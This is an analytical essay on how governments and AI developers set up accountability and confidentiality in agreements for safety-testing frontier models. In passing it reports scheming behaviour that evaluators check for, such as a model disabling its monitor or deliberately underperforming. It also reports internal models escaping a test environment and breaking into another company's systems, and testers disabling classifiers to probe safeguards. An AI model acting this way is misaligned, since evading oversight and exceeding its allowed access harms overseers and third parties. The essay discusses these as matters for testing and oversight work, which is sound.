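# Accountability and confidentiality in public-private agreements for AI safety testing

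## Who signs testing agreements, and why

Governments test advanced AI models mostly with the consent of developers, the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer signs an agreement with a government unit that lets government scientists work with a model, or read information about it, to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, done before the public can use the model.

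The two most important public testing bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The usual agreement is a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a signed statement of intended cooperation that courts generally will not enforce.

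### What each side lacks

A developer has a model before anyone else can use it, along with versions it will never sell. Commercial models have safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse requests such as writing working attack code. Someone who tests only the commercial version learns how well the safeguards hold, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got around them. So developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 US agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

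In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to open its laboratories to four private evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive model checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and time with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A public testing body sees material of this kind only if the developer chooses to share it.

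Governments have knowledge that no company can buy. A developer can hire hackers and biologists, but it cannot ordinarily read classified intelligence on what a hostile state is trying to build. CAISI draws on this intelligence through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several US agencies, and evaluators from across government may join the tests. AISI's partners include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (February 2025).

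A government tester can also offer independence from the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run or on outside assessors that companies pick. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. But the worry about companies picking their own assessors is fair, and it also applies to OpenAI's four evaluators.

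Developers give several reasons for wanting outside testers. Microsoft said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that tests show whether its systems work as intended and help it stay ahead of AI-driven cyber attacks. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that outside experts bring fresh perspectives. AISI's two aims, quoted in Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, are to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

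### The British agreements

British testing began before DSIT published its memoranda with developers. AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Isaac and Larter date its testing partnership with Google DeepMind to the same month. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). OpenAI's memorandum followed in July and Google DeepMind's in December.

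Testing takes up little room in these documents. According to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*, the Anthropic memorandum is largely about public services, with a passage on continued research with AISI into capabilities and security risks. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has sections on growth, adoption and infrastructure before one on technical information, where the parties agree that their work "may include" a new programme for sharing such information with AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) uses firmer wording, providing for "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models, its most advanced ones. That memorandum runs for 36 months. On the same day, AISI announced a separate research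 memorandum with Google DeepMind, under which the two will share data and ideas with each other and publish jointly, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*.

DSIT therefore has several interests. The Google DeepMind memorandum also covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of the company's Gemini model built around England's school curriculum. It adds that taking part would neither help nor harm the company in future public purchasing, evidently to address this difficulty. That clause deals with tendering, but a department that hopes for investment and cheap software may still find an unfavourable test result unwelcome.

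On 14 February 2025, the day after the Anthropic signing, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the move, and especially the partnership with the defence laboratory, as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The change affects the scope of testing agreements, since a developer should not expect AISI to check whether its model discriminates.

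### The American agreements

CAISI also began as an AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Under the memoranda, it would receive major new models from each company before and after their release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

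The Trump administration kept the unit and changed its purpose. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name, CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The department said CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found the core function largely the same. Both can be right, because the unit kept testing while also becoming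 an advocate for the industry it tests.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new directives, and a spokesperson told Axios that these partnerships now "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new agreements support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified evaluations of the 2025 mission. Tom's Hardware counted all five major American developers as covered, but did not include Meta among them.

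Insurance Journal (2026) attributes the timing of the agreements to a July 2025 pledge to vet models for national security risks and to officials' alarm at the hacking ability of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. The timing also suggests a motive for the companies. A day earlier, reports had appeared that the White House was considering compulsory review of models before release. A developer that expects compulsory review has reason to prefer a voluntary arrangement that it helped to write, although none of the five gave this as its reason. The White House ultimately chose a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities and completed it in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

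Anthropic's case shows that a company's testing agreement can be largely separate from its other dealings with the government. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open when it renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI.

By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agreements use the older abbreviation.

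Other governments have also signed agreements, though these usually commit to less. In October 2025 Japan's AI Safety Institute agreed with Anthropic to exchange information on evaluation methods, according to the institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) ("We have signed an MOC with Anthropic"). In November 2026 six countries and ten companies backed a "Paris call" in which the companies accept some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

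### Who answers to whom

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a minister, court, auditor or parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is more useful here than the broader one people often use, which is general praise for openness or good conduct.

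Scholars dispute the last condition, and some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from handing over information. But the consequence can be as mild as bad publicity, or pressure from someone other than the forum. The obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a voluntary testing agreement may qualify. Publishing information does not qualify by itself, because nobody in particular has to read it or ask questions about it.

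Suppose a developer sends a public testing body an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off, and the testers find that the model can break into a well-defended company network with almost no help. At least four relationships depend on that test.

The developer is accountable to the tester. It has to explain which version it sent and what protections customers will get, and the testers can question and judge that explanation. The consequences are weak. NIST describes the product improvements from its agreements as voluntary, so a bad result does not in itself stop a release. The developer risks a poor reputation with an office that works alongside the defence and intelligence agencies.

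The tester is also accountable to the developer. It holds a dangerous and valuable model that belongs to the developer, so it must be able to say who had access to the model and how it reached its finding. The developer has a strong sanction, because if it is dissatisfied it can share less next time, or nothing. Because access is voluntary, the developer has more leverage over the tester than the tester has over the developer, which is odd for a safety test.

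The tester also answers to the legislature, which in Britain it does through the minister. Ten days after the institute's change of name, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, to explain AISI's remit and promise further updates to both Houses. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a colleague repeated his written statement in the Lords the same day. Members can question a minister and call for a resignation, so this arrangement meets every part of the definition of accountability. However, Kyle's letter explains the institute's purpose without reporting on any particular test.

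The American line of accountability is harder to trace. As of May 2026, CAISI had no permanent basis in statute, and bills to give it one had not passed. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in that article feared that politics could alter or mute the findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring prominence and money to the centre, which has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

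Last, developer and tester both answer to the public, which is the weakest of the four forms of accountability. Bovens calls accountability to citizens and interest groups "social" and doubts that it is always full accountability, because such groups often have no power to judge or sanction. Citizens can read in a press release that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, but they cannot question anyone about the results.

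If the model in the example reached the market and criminals used it, the developer could point to the government's test, the testers could say they had no power to block the release, and the minister could blame both the developer and the testers. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and he observes that officials often leave before the bad results of their decisions become obvious. CAISI lost one director within days in April 2026 and his successor after a few months.

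### Three reasons for secrecy

Some of the information the two sides share is proprietary, meaning it is a company's confidential scientific or business knowledge and has commercial value. Examples are training methods, unreleased features and launch dates. A leak would help rivals at the developer's expense. The developer can waive confidentiality at any time, and much of the information loses its value over time. A launch date, for example, has no value as a secret after the launch.

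The danger of misuse is a separate reason for confidentiality. In the example above, the record of how the model broke into the network would help a criminal repeat the attack. The developer's permission is not enough to justify publishing it, because the harm would fall on strangers. Often the testers produced the dangerous material themselves, and no trade secret is involved. Instructions for a biological weapon remain dangerous, whereas a software flaw may become safe to discuss once someone has repaired it.

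The state controls national security secrecy, which covers what the government knows about its enemies and its own weak points. Neither the developer nor an individual scientist may lift it. It can also keep information from the developer, which may be told that its model did badly on a classified test but not what the questions were.

A single test report can contain a paragraph on how the company trained the model, a working attack, and a comparison with the methods of a foreign intelligence service. An editor could cut each for its own reason and publish the rest. If the parties treat the whole report as "sensitive", they also withhold facts that none of those reasons obviously covers, such as how many days the testers had or whether the developer repaired anything afterwards. A general promise of confidentiality therefore also shields both parties from any embarrassment those facts may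 cause.

Some promise of confidentiality is still necessary. Developers are unlikely to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if they expect the details to reach competitors or criminals, and without that access the government can test only the commercial version. But the same promise can leave outsiders unable to tell whether a test was thorough. Openness is easier in car safety because crash results don't show anyone how to cause harm. US government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, ABC News notes.

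Under Bovens's definition, an actor owes its account to a particular forum, which need not be the whole public, so confidentiality does not entirely rule out accountability. A parliamentary committee in closed session, or an auditor with security clearance, could read the full report and question the developer and the tester about it. Such a forum would need people who understand the tests, and someone other than those two parties would have to decide what it may see.

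## Choosing the legal form

A developer and a public testing body have to choose the legal form of their arrangement before they write terms on access or secrecy. The form determines whether a court would enforce those terms, and often whether outsiders can read them.

Arrangements for AI safety testing can take six main legal forms. The parties can sign a memorandum of understanding (MOU), an ordinary contract such as a non-disclosure agreement, or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a US statutory contract between a federal laboratory and an outside party. A government can also make testing a condition of buying a company's product, invite all developers into one voluntary framework, or pass a law. Several forms can apply at once. For example, a developer might sign an MOU on cooperation and a separate contract on confidentiality, and still have duties under a statute.

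| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Whether money may pass | Whether the text is public | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOU | Usually nobody, in law | Bad publicity, less cooperation | Rarely | Britain publishes its general memoranda; NIST announces agreements without their text | Fast |
| CRADA | The federal laboratory and the company | Contract remedies, or an end to the work | From company to laboratory only | NIST's consortium template is | Moderate; quicker with a template |
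| Ordinary contract or non-disclosure agreement | Whoever signs | Damages or a court order | Yes | Usually not | Fast with a standard form, slower without one |
| Condition of purchase | The supplier and the buying agency | Non-payment, or loss of the next contract | Yes, from government to company | Usually only in part | As fast as the purchase |
| Voluntary framework | Officials, but no developer | Loss of goodwill | The US order of June 2026 provides for none | The US order is; the framework was not by September 2026 | Two months in the US case |
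| Statutory duty | Every company within the law's definitions | Fines or other penalties | Fines to the state | Yes | Years |

### Memoranda of understanding

In English law, two parties make a contract only if they intend to create legal relations, so they can avoid making one by saying that they have no such intention. All three published British memoranda do this. Anthropic and DSIT describe their *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The OpenAI memorandum uses the same words, and the Google DeepMind memorandum uses nearly the same ones. If OpenAI stopped working with AISI, the government could not sue to enforce the memorandum.

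The memoranda also promise very little testing. Anthropic and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks, but no clause gives AISI a model to test. The text that the UK government published sets no date for OpenAI's possible programme for sharing technical information and does not list what the company would share. Google DeepMind's promise of priority technical access goes furthest, but it does not specify which models AISI will receive, how long before release, whether their safeguards will be on, or who AISI has priority over.

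The Google DeepMind memorandum is the most lawyerly of the three. According to the UK government's text, it names Google LLC of Mountain View, California, as the company party, rules out any financial commitment, and forbids the parties to process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. As this last term shows, the parties to a non-binding memorandum can record what they hope to do and sign a binding agreement when a particular activity requires one.

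The phrase "without prejudice to any binding agreements" leaves room for such documents but does not prove that any exist. AISI had been testing Google DeepMind's models for two years when the company signed this memorandum, so the testing cannot have depended on it. The separate research memorandum does not seem to be the basis for the testing either, because Isaac and Larter present it as a move beyond testing into wider research, on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and simulating economic tasks.

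Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is also non-binding. The government describes it as one of the "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements that set expectations" and says it is open to similar arrangements with other companies.

The American agreements are harder to classify. ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic* described the 2024 documents as a memorandum of understanding, and CAISI still uses that term for the renegotiated versions. But a memorandum can contain an enforceable promise of secrecy, so readers can tell whether the agreements are binding only from the text. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* includes none of the clauses, and NIST did not publish the agreements alongside it, whereas DSIT published its memoranda. A freedom-of-information request is the usual way to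 obtain such a document, but US law exempts confidential commercial information, so even a successful request might produce heavily redacted pages.

### CRADAs and ordinary contracts

Congress created the CRADA in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could do research with companies. Under the statute, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property, but it cannot give the company money. The company can contribute all of these and can also pay the laboratory. Each side must provide what it promised in the agreement, which makes a CRADA much more binding than the British memoranda.

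NIST published a CRADA template in December 2023 for its AI Safety Institute Consortium (since renamed the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium), a group of outside organisations that helps it develop ways of measuring AI systems. Any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models may apply, and those NIST selects generally have to sign the CRADA. The template commits them to joint research and includes clauses on confidentiality and termination. A university and a large developer can therefore start from the same terms, which both can read before applying.

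This public template covers the shared science of measurement and is not the text of CAISI's testing agreements. Clause 4.6 leaves tests of specific models that raise national security concerns to separate agreements, and these are the tests that most need outside scrutiny.

NIST can also evaluate AI under an ordinary contract. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which assesses models and systems that outsiders submit, has a public form called the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*. The form covers the transfer of software, login credentials and AI-generated data. NIST cites its general research powers and a section of law on AI as its authority to sign, and does not rely on the CRADA statute. A company fills in its name at the top, so the parties have much less to negotiate than with a new document.

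The simplest ordinary contract is a non-disclosure agreement, in which the recipient of a secret promises to keep it but the owner does not have to share anything. If a developer and a public testing body combine a non-binding memorandum on access with a binding non-disclosure agreement, the tester can face legal consequences for disclosing secrets, but the developer faces none for withholding a model. This would formalise the imbalance that already exists when access is voluntary. Fairer documents would also bind the developer at least to deliver a named model by a certain date once both sides have agreed on a test.

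### Testing as a condition of purchase

A government that buys AI can refuse to pay, which gives it leverage it lacks when it only tests. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes using this leverage through "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the US defence and homeland security departments can sign outside the usual purchasing rules. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon used such agreements to commission prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

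Under the proposal, an agency would first decide what test results it expects from a model and write them into the prototype agreement as measures of success. It would then run the tests. A company would receive the much larger production agreement only if its model met those expectations.

Pistillo and Stix focus mainly on scheming, in which a model pursues goals that its developer or user did not intend and hides its aims or abilities. An agency could check, for example, whether a model tries to switch off the system that monitors it, or deliberately does badly on a test. Their organisation, Apollo Research, runs such evaluations and so has an interest in demand for them. But the same contract could also require tests unrelated to scheming, such as whether a model helps with cyber attacks.

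Under a procurement contract, a company that failed the test would lose money, a stronger consequence than it would face under an MOU. However, these contracts are for custom versions of models, built for classified work and sometimes trained further on the department's own data, so a good result is weak evidence about the version the public uses. Developers that don't sell to the government avoid the test. The buyer may also want the product badly enough to overlook a poor result.

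Tying tests to government purchases would also expose the tests to commercial and political disputes. If CAISI's right to test Anthropic's models had depended on the company's Pentagon contract, the company's dispute with the Pentagon might have ended the government's access to a very capable hacking model just when officials were most worried about it.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The order requires them to consult NIST, through the Commerce Department, but does not mention CAISI.

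A developer that chooses to take part first asks the government whether the model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials, based on classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. If it does count, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government also helps to choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

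The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive it, so a developer that offers three days still complies. The partners may receive the model well before the public does, as when Anthropic released Mythos first to selected partners in April 2026. The government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public. News reports often simplify this timing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described access for up to 30 days before release.

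The order also limits its own force. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, though Congress could still create such a system by law. Section 5(c) provides that the order gives nobody a right enforceable against the United States, so a company whose model leaked from a government computer could not sue under the order itself, even though the order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and protection against insiders. The company would need a separate contract or another law.

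Days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed how voluntary the framework would be in practice among the open questions, along with the review process and the definition of a frontier model. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but argued that it builds significant institutions, including the NSA's classified benchmarks and a period of government review before release. This seems right. Once the NSA has a process for designating dangerous models, a bank or a hospital may ask why a developer has not used it. A future Congress could also make the existing process compulsory without designing a new one, but neither possibility gives the government power over a developer that refuses today.

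A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished on time, on 1 August. The order had required them to design the framework "with AI developers", yet Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House briefing on 4 August. They may have commented on earlier ideas. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text on 10 September, so companies outside the briefings must decide whether to join without being able to read it.

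### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and to keep an internal team to check whether the controls work. The companies also promised to hire an external auditor and have a board committee review compliance.

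This arrangement differs from government testing, although politicians may present it as a substitute. The Accord gives public testing bodies no access to a model. The company picks and pays its own auditor, and its directors consider the results. In Bovens's terms, the board is a forum of sorts, since it can question and dismiss managers, but it owes its loyalty to the company.

The commitments are "morally binding", a phrase Duball quotes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and no court can enforce a moral obligation. Breaking them might still cause legal trouble in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but it is hard to say whether a one-page pledge like this is specific enough for such a case.

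The promises became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates let a journalist ask on 1 January whether each company has an auditor. But the White House statement that Reuters reported included no penalty for missing a date and no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

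### Duties in law

The European Union has gone furthest towards compulsory testing. Its AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

The Commission would normally start by using Article 91 to require a provider to hand over the technical documentation it must keep under the Act, along with any further information needed to assess its compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model directly. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious harms that could spread across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through a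 software interface or other technical means, including source code.

A provider that refuses access, deliberately or through negligence, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

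The Commission can compel an evaluation, whereas under the June order the US government can only request one. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so the Commission's power is strongest over models that customers already have. In the earlier example of the network-hacking model, CAISI might learn of the model's abilities before release if the developer cooperates. The AI Office could compel an evaluation after release, but criminals might already be using the model by then.

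The Illinois law SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers from 2028. The auditors will be private, as under the Accord, whose auditors should start more than a year earlier. But under the Illinois law, a developer cannot drop the audit when it becomes inconvenient. Because the audits are annual rather than tied to each new model, a company may release several models between audits.

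### Consent or compulsion

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. The June order produced a framework in two months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect more than five years later. A government that had waited for a statute would have had no test results for Mythos in spring 2026. This advantage shrinks with time, however. Once a law is in force, officials don't have to persuade each new developer to sign or, as CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic, renegotiate agreements when an administration changes its priorities.

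Supporters also expect developers to be more candid when they take part by consent. A developer may tell a partner about a worrying result that it would keep from a regulator, and may supply a model without safeguards even though no law requires it to. A company that fears a fine has reason to send exactly what the law demands, after its lawyers have read it. This is plausible, and NIST's statement that developers "frequently" provide models with weaker safeguards or none gives it some support. But "frequently" allows for exceptions, and no outsider can check what the developers held back. The AI Act also leaves room for informal conversation, because the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it formally demands information or access.

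Another argument for agreements is their flexibility. NIST says it drafted the May 2026 agreements so that they could be adapted quickly as AI advances. A statute that listed particular tests would soon be out of date, and amending it could take years. This is a good reason to keep lists of tests out of statutes, but a weaker reason to have no statute, since a legislature can require access and leave the choice of tests to scientists, roughly as Article 92 does. Flexible terms also tend to favour the party with more bargaining power, which in AI testing is usually the developer.

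Londono (2026) makes a qualified case for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the Accord a positive step in many ways but says that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, is much more critical of voluntary promises. He said that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris call of November 2026 but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). "Never" is too strong, since voluntary agreements have already given CAISI and AISI access to unreleased models. His point works better as a warning about what happens when a developer no longer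 wants to cooperate.

The main reason for a legal duty is that under an MOU a developer may refuse a test just when it would be most valuable. A developer with a dangerous model and an expensive launch planned for next week has a much stronger reason to refuse than one with a harmless model. A legal duty makes refusal harder, but a company can still avoid testing by keeping its model off the European market. An office with legal powers but few skilled testers may also learn less than a well-staffed one that relies on goodwill, so any law would have to come with money for testers. CAISI's present budget would be small for an office with compulsory powers over the whole industry.

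Legal duties also treat competitors alike. If one developer waits 30 days for a government review and its rival does not, the first loses a month of sales. The secrecy of the US framework also puts companies without access to it at a disadvantage. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this secrecy. The usual objection to uniform duties is that they burden small companies more, since an audit that is a minor expense for OpenAI could take up much of a small company's budget. Lawmakers can exempt small companies or less capable models, and the AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. Such exemptions seem reasonable so long as they depend on what a model can do, because a small company can also build a dangerous one.

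The best arrangement is probably a short law that requires developers to give access to their models before release, with agreements to settle the practical details. The law would stop developers from withdrawing, and the agreements could change as quickly as the models do. Neither the EU nor the United States has quite this combination, since the EU's powers mostly apply too late and the American framework does not require developers to give access.

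The American position could change. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats would need either the president's agreement or many Republican votes to impose a duty, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster, and Democrats took full control of six more states in the same elections.

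## Writing the terms on access, timing and responsibility for harm

A developer can keep every promise in a testing agreement and still leave the testers little chance of finding anything. It might send its model three days before launch, with all the safeguards on and a cap on how many questions the testers may ask. So whatever legal form the parties choose, they need to write down which models the testers will get, in what condition and for how long. They also need to settle who is responsible if the test itself harms someone.

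Outsiders can rarely compare the terms developers have accepted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually give outside assessors access to private information through individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees. Evidence of actual practice comes mainly from the testers' own reports and from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe how they tested it.

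### Which models count

The American memoranda of 2024 covered each company's major new models, so the parties could disagree about whether a model is major or new. Developers release updates between their big launches, and an update can be much better at hacking than the model it replaces.

Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 shows the difficulty. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a Financial Times report, says that the company did not let AISI test the model before launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 has relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. Under a loosely worded agreement, a developer could therefore say that such a model was a mere update, or that supplying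 a few partners was not a release. Anthropic needed neither argument, because its British memorandum did not promise AISI any models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI could still find problems later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in Congress on 10 November 2026. The bill would make developers submit covered models to the NSA before first release and again before deploying substantially modified versions, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A testing agreement could use the same idea and define "substantial modification", which might cover any change that gives the model new tools, loosens a safeguard or raises its score on the developer's own hacking tests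 by an agreed amount.

The agreement should also define "release" to include release to selected partners, but that definition would still miss models that a developer builds only for itself. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), companies increasingly use their most capable models internally to write code and run experiments, and any test that depends on a planned public launch can miss these models. Internal models can still cause harm outside the company. In July 2026, internal OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agreement can cover such models by requiring testing when a model is first widely used inside the company, as well as when it is launched publicly.

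### Which version, and with what safeguards

A developer may still be training the model when testers get access. It then sends them a checkpoint and later replaces it, so a finding about the first version may not hold for the second. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions end.

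Everyone has to know which version of the model the testers used. The agreement can require the developer to identify each version by a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. However, testers who reach the model only through the developer's servers cannot compute the hash themselves. They have to trust the developer that nobody has changed the model, unless the agreement also lets them inspect the server's records.

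The parties should then list each safeguard and state whether it is on. If a developer turns off only the classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests or answers), the model may still refuse because of its training, and the testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on a hacking test in July 2026, the institute can disable the classifiers because it is a trusted testing partner, and does so to measure the most a model can do.

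Testers also need the version with safeguards that customers will get. Testing only the unprotected version can show that the model is dangerous without safeguards, but not whether the safeguards work. Testers need enough attempts with both versions, because some models succeed at a hard task only once in fifty attempts, and a low limit can make a dangerous model look harmless. The agreement should therefore state the limit, the tools the model may use, and whether testers can read its full written reasoning.

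### Documents and staff

Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Anthropic's September 2025 account of this work described more extensive access. eWeek reported that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data about the classifiers, which they used while trying to get around the protections.

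Criminals outnumber government testers and have more time. Telling the testers how a filter works partly makes up for this, because they can go straight to its likely weak points. A developer might still object that criminals do not have the documents given to testers, so a test that uses them exaggerates the risk. It seems fair to ask the testers to report separately what they could do with the documents and what they could do without them.

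It is hard to list in advance every document a tester will need. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators working inside a company receive any further information they request by default, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and shares it with them. The same rule could apply to remote testers. It would make the security burden harder for developers to predict, and arguments over requests could slow the test. But when a developer refuses a request and explains why, testers know what information they lack and can record that limit in the report.

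Testers need access to the developer's staff as much as to its documents, because an engineer who built a filter may know about a weakness that nobody wrote down. At a minimum, the agreement should name one person at the developer who must answer questions within a day, since a three-day wait for a reply uses up nearly half of a week-long test.

### Other agencies and classified tests

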